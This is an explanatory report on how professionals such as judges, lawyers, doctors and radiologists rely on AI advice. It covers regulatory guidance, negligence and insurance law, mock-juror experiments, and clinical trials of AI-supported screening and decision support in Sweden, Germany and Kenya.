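Judges have made the same mistakes. In June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order, drafted by one side's lawyer and signed by the trial judge, because it relied on cases that didn't exist. The following month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

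In interim guidance issued at the end of July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office advised judges and staff to verify AI output independently and cautioned them against delegating decisions to AI. New York's policy, issued the same year, treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing, and the courts' advisory committee believes a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment. The judiciary in England and Wales updated its own guidance in October 2025.

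In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. But a judge who doesn't check AI output faces lighter consequences than a lawyer does. The judge isn't fined, and the usual remedy is a corrected ruling or an appeal. Detection also depends on lawyers, who may hesitate to accuse the judge deciding their case.

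### How health regulators approach the same duty

Health regulators have been slower to write specific rules. In February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees ten regulators of health and social care professionals in the UK, held a workshop on AI with regulators, patients and members of the public. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) report in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* that participants preferred helping professionals apply existing standards to AI over inventing new ethical principles. One group compared AI-written notes with dictated ones, where the person dictating has always had to check the typed version before signing it.

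The comparison works less well for advice than for notes, which the clinician can check because she was in the room and knows what the patient said. A GP who asks an AI tool about an antibiotic may do so because she doesn't know the answer, and unlike a lawyer she has no opponent who will check it. Any mistake goes into a confidential record that probably nobody will examine if the patient recovers, so a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty to check the way courts enforce one for citations.

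Participants also warned against placing sole responsibility on frontline staff for risks the wider system creates. Smith and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Participants wanted AI tools to meet safety and efficacy standards before staff use them, so that a nurse could reasonably assume someone had tested them.

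This differs in emphasis from the SRA's notice, under which solicitors remain accountable for all their work, though firms must also have proper systems and supervision. Each approach suits a different kind of error. A solicitor can confirm in minutes that a case exists, so it is fair to hold her responsible if she doesn't. But a nurse on a ward cannot discover that a tool underestimates risk in some groups of patients, and a solicitor cannot measure how often her research tool misses a binding case. Williams makes a similar complaint about New York, where official reports have told legal aid programmes to track their AI tools' error rates themselves.

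The workshop's findings are not recommendations. Professionals who use AI did not take part because they had separate events, so the participants could not report from experience how much time clinicians in a busy clinic have to check AI output.

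## Negligence law and professional insurance

A negligence claim can succeed only if someone has suffered harm and sues, whereas a regulator can discipline a lawyer for an invented citation that harmed nobody. Suppose the GP's patient has a serious bleed because the antibiotic strengthened the effect of his warfarin. To win compensation, he must show that the GP owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the bleed. If she used an AI tool, the court will ask whether a competent GP would have followed its advice or checked it. If she could have used one but didn't, the court will ask whether a competent GP would have sought its advice.

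The prospect of a negligence claim should influence a GP long before anyone sues. If she expects a court to blame her for skipping the drug reference, she has a reason to check it. Other professionals have less to fear. Judges are immune from such claims, and someone whom a caseworker wrongly refuses a benefit usually has to appeal rather than sue.

### How courts would judge reliance on AI

English courts start from the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did. Under a later case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Judges use expert witnesses and regulators' guidance to learn what competent professionals do.

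*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) applies this law to AI. It is a legal statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to be highly influential (*FutureProof*, 2026).

What counts as reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a doctor who does not understand her AI tool well enough, or who fails to oversee its output properly, risks a finding of negligence. Telling the client about the AI does not help, according to Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026), because the professional still has to choose and supervise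 the tool competently.

The law does not require professionals to catch every AI error. If a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, she can argue that she did not breach her duty of care, and the claim against her may fail. A GP who followed a well-tested tool that her practice had trained her to use would have a much better defence than one who copied a dose from a general chatbot.

Courts have barely begun to apply these principles to AI advice, and there seems to be no reported judgment on whether a professional was negligent for following or rejecting such advice. Vos wrote in the foreword to the statement that few cases had reached the courts. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the statement mentions a Canadian ruling that held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statements. That case concerned what a business told a customer,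 so it is of little help in deciding how far a doctor or solicitor may trust AI.

### Eight possible cases

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined the liability of American doctors in an article in *JAMA*. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they analysed eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and this injured the patient. The table applies that rule, assuming that either the usual treatment or an unusual one is right for the patient.

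| AI recommends | The AI is | The doctor | The patient is | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Usual treatment | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| Usual treatment | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No |
| Usual treatment | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual treatment | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual treatment | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No |
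| Unusual treatment | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

A doctor who always gives the usual treatment is never liable under this rule, no matter how often the AI correctly recommends something else. Suppose it recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows it every time harms 20 patients and is liable to all of them, while a doctor who gives everyone the usual dose harms 80 and is liable to none. Price and his colleagues concluded that the safest way for doctors to use AI was to confirm what they already planned to do, and that the law gave them a reason to "minimize the potential value of AI".

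Doctors also get no credit under the rule for catching the AI's mistakes. Rejecting wrong advice is half of good reliance, but in the two rows where the doctor does so, the patient is unharmed and nobody sues, so a court will never hear about it.

Price and his colleagues expected the law to change as AI improved. HealthExec quotes their prediction that following AI advice to depart from the usual treatment would become a defence "well before" courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the shift towards liability for rejecting AI advice may already have begun.

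### What mock jurors decided

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the 2019 analysis on a representative sample of American adults, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks. These participants each read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

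*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. The study included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

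| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

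The doctor gives the usual dose in both the first and last rows, but Americans rated her less reasonable when she had rejected AI advice to do so, which suggests that jurors consider more than whether the treatment was usual. In 2020 they even preferred the doctor who had accepted the unusual dose to the one who had rejected it, although by 2023 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Usual practice therefore protects a doctor less than Price and his colleagues assumed when an AI tool has recommended something else. All four groups rated the doctor lowest when she rejected advice that agreed with usual practice.

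In these ratings, participants may have been blaming doctors for ignoring a correct warning rather than for disagreeing with AI. The patient always came to harm, so the advice was correct whenever a doctor rejected it and wrong whenever a doctor accepted it. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides. The American penalty for rejecting usual-dose advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two experiments, so it may not be stable.

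Radiologists face a simpler version of the problem when they miss something the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI system had either missed the problem too or flagged it, with or without the system's error rate.

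In the brain case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Nearly 75% did when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, but 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that this was not significantly different from having no AI. The AI's disagreement therefore hurt the radiologist's case considerably, but she gained little protection when it agreed with her.

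When participants learned how often the AI wrongly declares a scan clear, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where both the defendant and the AI had missed the bleed. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to treat AI as magic. Measuring its tool's error rate may therefore help a hospital defend its staff, and help the staff judge when to trust the tool.

In a follow-up, the radiologist made the same mistake after the same correct AI warning, but some participants read that she had first examined the scan without AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had looked before and after. The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist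 working without AI in the earlier experiment.

This gives radiologists a legal reason to form their own view before seeing the AI's, a step missing from the caseworker's files. However, AI cut reading time by about a third in the knee-scan study, and radiologists who read each scan both without and with AI would lose that saving.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that a radiologist who disagrees with AI risks too much if she turns out to be wrong, so her more likely response is to order another test, which leaves the patient with the worry and discomfort. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the same legal risk in November.

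Whether this pressure improves decisions depends on who feels it. Fear of disagreeing with the knee-scan tool would probably have made the non-specialists more accurate and the experts less accurate.

### When failing to use AI could be negligent

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use or suggest AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost; an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review; and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for searching a large volume of documents.

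None of these is negligent merely because the tool exists. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used it in that situation. This standard fits the knee-scan results, since a non-specialist would find it harder than an expert to justify working without the tool. Cripps suggests that courts will consider whether AI would have materially improved the quality, speed or cost of the work, or reduced the risk of error.

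The medical profession largely decides when the standard of care requires AI, through its guidance and expert witnesses. Most expert witnesses would probably now defend a doctor who works without AI, since few physicians use it for diagnosis. Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not consider AI part of the standard of care but often expected it to become so, according to Medical Economics (2025).

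If negligence is judged by usual practice, a profession that is slow to change can avoid liability for years, because nobody is negligent until most colleagues have changed. Courts have sometimes found negligence sooner. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, judges held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them. Under *Bolitho*, an English judge could reach a similar conclusion if a profession had no logical ground for ignoring a cheap and accurate tool. Custom has traditionally given American doctors more protection, but Tobia and colleagues note that some states now judge them by what a reasonable physician would do.

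Even then, the patient would have to prove that the AI would probably have prevented the harm. This should be easiest in radiology, where an expert can run the tool on the stored scan. It would be much harder to show what a chatbot would have told the GP about an antibiotic, since the answer depends on how she would have worded her question and on a version of the model that may no longer exist by the trial. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce expects experts to test different prompts, but a plausible answer in a later test is weak evidence of what she would have read.

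The individual may also be the wrong defendant. A hospital radiologist cannot normally buy an AI system herself, so a claim over the lack of one would make more sense against the hospital. A solicitor in sole practice or a GP who owns her practice decides both whether to buy a system and whether to use it.

### Who should pay for the AI's mistakes

Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned at the Pharmacy Show in Birmingham on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while the regulation of AI is in its infancy. He was discussing the idea of keeping a "professional in the loop" (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A liability sink is someone who takes on legal responsibility for a system's errors, much as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for them. A pharmacist who approves prescriptions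 that an AI has already screened can end up as both, even if the provider chose how the tool works and her employer set the number of prescriptions she must approve each hour.

In England, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so an injured patient does not have to rely on the pharmacist's or doctor's own money. An NHS trust also owes patients a duty of care that it cannot pass to anyone else. The trust therefore cannot escape a claim by blaming a defective AI tool, though it can seek a contribution from the developer. Professionals still face an investigation, damage to their reputation and possibly action by their regulator.

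Patients who sue the provider directly face other obstacles. According to Clyde & Co, strict liability for defective products probably does not cover most software that is not built into a physical product, although the Law Commission plans to review this. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that developers are more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input. Adding a human reviewer may therefore shift liability towards that reviewer.

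*AI in Practice* (McNerlin, McArdle et al., 2026) describes a "liability gap" in which AI providers limit their liability by contract, the professional firm remains responsible, and its insurer bears the loss.

The usual defence of holding the professional liable is that somebody must have a strong reason to read the output, and the professional is the last person who can stop an error. Clients and insurers also know whom to hold to account when responsibility is clear. As with the duty to check, this argument is persuasive only for errors the professional could have found. Liability for other errors is more likely to make her avoid the tool or order extra tests to protect herself. One British GP surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared being sued for not doing "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

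Liability for doctors can also affect AI developers indirectly. *AI Bias Liability* presents an economic model of tools that are less accurate for disadvantaged patients. In the model, a small increase in doctors' liability makes them use the tool less on those patients. A larger increase leads the developer to improve the tool's accuracy for those patients, and doctors start using it on them again. The model assumes that the developer responds when doctors use the tool less, which may be optimistic if hospitals sign long contracts or doctors cannot tell which patients the tool is less accurate for.

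The American Medical Association wants legislators to divide responsibility more directly. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association called in November for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors caused by products they required doctors to use. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

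If whoever requires a tool had to pay for its errors, hospitals would have a reason to test a tool before requiring doctors to use it. Protecting doctors who use a tool "as intended" is less straightforward. If the vendor's instructions require doctors to verify every output independently, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the tool as intended and loses the protection when she needs it. If the instructions require very little, she has less reason to check. How well the protection worked would depend largely on whether the instructions described checks that a doctor could realistically make in a normal clinic.

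### What insurers can require in advance

Courts set the standard of care one claim at a time, often years after the professional's decision. An insurer can ask how a firm uses AI before agreeing to cover it. It can then charge more if the answers are poor, make checking AI advice a condition of cover, or exclude AI-related claims. It also has a financial interest in catching errors that the professional might prefer not to spend time looking for.

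The solicitor's lease summary shows how a premium discount could work. Checking the summary cost £30 of her time and prevented an average loss of £140, but only £14 of that would have fallen on her. Suppose her insurer would bear £4,000 of the £5,000 loss from an error. The check would then save the insurer an average of 0.04 × 0.7 × £4,000 = £112. The insurer could take £20 off the premium for each lease checked and still be £92 better off. If the solicitor received that discount, her benefit from checking would rise from £14 to £34, slightly more than the £30 cost. However, the discount would go to the firm, so this works only if the firm gives her paid time for the check.

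The insurer also has to know that she made the check. A partner fills in the firm's application form perhaps once a year. The form can establish that the firm has an AI policy, but not whether a tired solicitor followed it. In *Mind the Gap*, McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues (2026) advise underwriters to ask who is responsible for verification and how long it would take to discover errors. They warn that human review ranges from a rigorous, documented process to a cursory signature by someone without the expertise or time to do more. An insurer would learn more by asking how many AI-assisted documents each reviewer signs in a day and requesting a sample of the reviewers' corrections.

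Insurers can get better evidence once a claim arrives. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such notes could make a thoughtful decision much easier to defend. But a GP who had to write them for every quick question might stop using the chatbot, or stop recording that she had used it. Recording why a clinician rejected advice would be at least as useful, given how mock jurors treat doctors who disagree with AI.

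Professional insurers had not settled on standard terms for AI by mid-2026. American insurers had begun to exclude AI risks more broadly than most policyholders expected, according to McNerlin and colleagues. Such exclusions were not yet standard in the UK. Many policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted work, an ambiguity insurers call "silent AI". English solicitors have some protection because the SRA's minimum terms for their compulsory insurance restrict what insurers may exclude.

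There appears to be no published evidence yet that any of these terms has changed how often professionals consult AI or check its output. A broad exclusion may work badly, because it gives firms a reason to avoid AI where it would help and staff a reason to hide their use of it. A condition requiring a specific check would be more useful, provided the insurer updated it as the tools improved.

Many professional policies cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake occurred. A solicitor might draft a will with AI in 2026 under a policy that covers the work, and a mistake in the will might emerge only when the client dies twenty years later. The policy she had when she decided whether to check the will would not pay, because the claim came after it ended. If insurers have excluded AI by then, a policy in force at that point would not pay either.

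## Arranging the work so that people use advice well

Regulators, courts and insurers mostly tell professionals what to do with AI advice, or penalize them for mistakes. An employer or software maker can change the work itself. A GP's prescribing software could show its antibiotic advice before she types a prescription, after she types it, or only if the prescription conflicts with the advice. This choice can affect what she prescribes without her having to remember a rule.

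Two trials that used the same diagnostic cases suggest how much the arrangement matters. In the first, from 2024, doctors who could use GPT-4 however they liked scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the second, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 with a fixed procedure. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% or 85%, depending on which went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The AI alone did no better than in the earlier trial, so the procedure probably explains much of the gain, though the two trials involved different doctors.

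### Who goes first

If a professional forms her own view before she sees the AI's answer, that answer can't anchor her initial judgment. The software can also store her first view, a record that the caseworker's files lack. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this order at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who treated the same patients then assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

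The main drawback of having professionals do the work before they see the AI's answer is the extra time it takes. Showing the AI's answer first is quicker and gives less experienced people a better starting point, but that answer may be wrong. Sánchez cites small studies in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Everett and colleagues compared showing doctors the AI's answer first with having them give their own answer first. Overall, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did about 9% better. The AI was more accurate than the doctors, so being anchored to its answer helped them on average. With a weaker AI, doctors might do better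 by answering first.

The doctor-first order had an unexpected weakness, because the AI apparently anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little and may make a mistaken doctor more confident. Software could avoid this by completing the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's.

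AI can also advise while the professional is still working. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who had this help listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it.

### Showing advice only when it matters

Software can show advice only when the AI's recommendation differs from the professional's or when it detects a serious risk. This saves time and limits interruptions to cases where advice could change the decision. However, people may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. If the GP's software usually warns her about dangerous antibiotics, she may stop thinking about warfarin when no warning appears.

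Confidence could also determine when people see advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI should handle the cases it is confident about and that clinicians should handle the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure.

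Dividing cases like this saves the most work, but nobody catches the mistakes the AI makes in its share. The approach is easiest to justify for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. The system detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

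Another option is a second reader, either a person or an AI system. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second reader saw the first one's verdict and copied it half the time, both would miss 12%. Both figures would be higher in practice because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. A second reader helps most when neither reader sees the other's answer, but someone then has to settle their disagreements.

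The ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening tested two ways of using AI. When AI replaced one of the usual two radiologists, the AI and the remaining radiologist found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding AI to two radiologists, who did not see its results, also outperformed two radiologists alone.

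### Forced pauses and explanations

A forced pause requires someone to do a task, such as completing a checklist or naming an alternative diagnosis, before she can accept advice. Researchers call these tasks cognitive forcing functions. They are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting any plausible answer.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Busy staff may try to bypass a step they dislike, and an employer may remove it.

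Evidence on language models is less encouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give these models in decisions, cites experiments suggesting that forcing people to take an extra step can make automation bias worse. One of them made people read first, highlight text or form their own view. One possible reason is that completing the extra step makes people feel they have already checked the advice.

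Explanations give the professional something to check, such as a passage from a guideline or a marked area on a scan. They can also make a wrong answer more convincing, which may be why adding examples had mixed results in the experiment on explanation styles. *Who Does What?* warns that using a language model mainly to explain may increase over-reliance.

An explanation also doesn't show the AI's level of confidence. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a model that assigns a 52% probability to a bone marrow cell being of a type used to diagnose a blood cancer, and 48% to it being another type. Software that reports only the more likely type hides how close the probabilities were. Gitau would have the model leave such cells to an expert, and would make it easy for the expert to disagree with the model's other classifications.

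### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but many countries have too few radiologists to do this easily. Sweden's MASAI trial and Germany's PRAIM study tested different ways of using AI to help.

In MASAI, AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows why this can work. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so most of these cancers would get a second reading.

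In PRAIM, two radiologists still read each examination. The AI labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the radiologist first read these without being told. If she judged one unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted her to reconsider and showed her where to look. Radiologists thus saw the AI's advice before reading the easy cases, but on the most worrying ones they saw it only if they disagreed with it.

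The table combines the PRAIM results from Eisemann and colleagues, the earlier MASAI results from Sánchez's account, and the final MASAI results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The MASAI group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
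|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Decided at random | Radiologists chose for each examination |
| Women screened with AI | 53,043 | 260,739 |
| Women screened without AI | 52,872 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 and 38.3, after adjustment |
| Change in reading work | 44% less | Not measured directly |

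If standard practice takes two readings per examination, a 44% reduction leaves about 1.12, so roughly one examination in nine had a second reader.

The most important test in MASAI was whether single reading let through more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of them with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the results were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

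Because MASAI tested assigning readers by risk and marking suspicious areas together, its results can't separate the two effects. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 52%. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but nobody could tell until later screening rounds and follow-up.

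PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing which software to use. Some read the normal examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't zoom in on all four images together, and partly because their notes didn't display well in colleagues' software. This left a higher share of cancers in the group without AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the statistical adjustment. Some of PRAIM's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

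Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that label, but they also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. At an average of 39 seconds each, one radiologist would need about 1,700 hours to read them all, or 84 hours per cancer found. Whether reading them is worthwhile depends on what else radiologists could do with the time, and on how much worse people think it is for a machine to miss a cancer than for a person to miss one.

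### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records software that let clinical officers ask a language model for feedback. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinical officers used it in only about 60% of visits. In an audit of 100 cases, Penda found no harmful advice, but staff often ignored correct and useful advice.

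Penda therefore rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks it. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, and the officer can open it or ignore it. A red alert appears on top of the record, and she must read and acknowledge it before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

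Much of the work went into details like timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that staff could not realistically fill, so the team relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick because staff were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

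From the end of January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. The software also checked the other half's records but hid the results, which let Penda see what would have happened without alerts. At first, the groups differed little. In both, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one serious concern unresolved, which Penda called "left in red".

The team reviewed the red alerts, found that most were sound, and changed the rollout. It sped up the software, which had been too slow in busy clinics. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached others, and managers showed clinical officers how their "left in red" rates compared with their peers'. Penda also asked staff to write their notes during the visit, since advice on a prescription was useless once the patient had collected the drugs. The "left in red" rate then fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed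 at 40% without it. The clinical officers who ignored the most alerts did not improve by the end.

Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 of the 39,849 visits without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | After the rollout changed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
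| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions are more convincing, and amount to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. But the raters agreed only moderately more often than they would by chance, and they judged written records, which AI Consult also improves. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

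*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether AI Consult helped patients get better. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the difference could still be due to chance. An expert panel did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinical officers had used the tool.

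The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, such as halving the failure rate. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child whose illness she would have missed "on any other day". Such cases could matter greatly to a few families without noticeably changing an average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate was either 23% or 80%, depending on whether partly following advice counts as an override. The panel thought only 28% of the officers' responses were justified. Since most of the advice was good, under-reliance was probably a bigger problem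 than over-reliance, even though officers could not continue without seeing the alert.

### Taking away the decision to consult

These designs largely remove the professional's choice of whether to consult AI. Penda's first version left the choice to clinical officers, who didn't consult it in about 40% of visits. The second version checks every visit. In MASAI, AI scored every mammogram before a radiologist saw it, and the score also determined whether a second person would check the mammogram.

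This is simpler for the authority than a consultation mandate. Nobody has to ask for advice, so the authority doesn't need a penalty or a way to detect people who fail to ask. Like a broad mandate, this approach also reaches professionals who are confident but wrong. Individuals still decide how much weight to give the advice, and the red alerts in Kenya show how much can still go wrong in that decision.

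In PRAIM, radiologists could choose when to use the AI, and their choices depended partly on things as minor as a missing zoom feature. An employer who wants staff to consult AI may achieve more by fixing small problems like this than by writing a policy.

The person who sets the threshold for an alert now makes part of the decision for everyone. A wrong threshold affects thousands of cases, and the professional may never know that the tool nearly warned her. She also has less reason to form the habit of asking, which could matter if she moves to a workplace without the tool.

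### Where good design runs out

Alert fatigue limits any design that depends on warnings. In Medicare's demonstration of scan-ordering software, clinicians seldom changed an order in response to a poor rating. Some probably had good reasons for keeping their orders, but warnings that change so few decisions mostly just interrupt clinicians' work.

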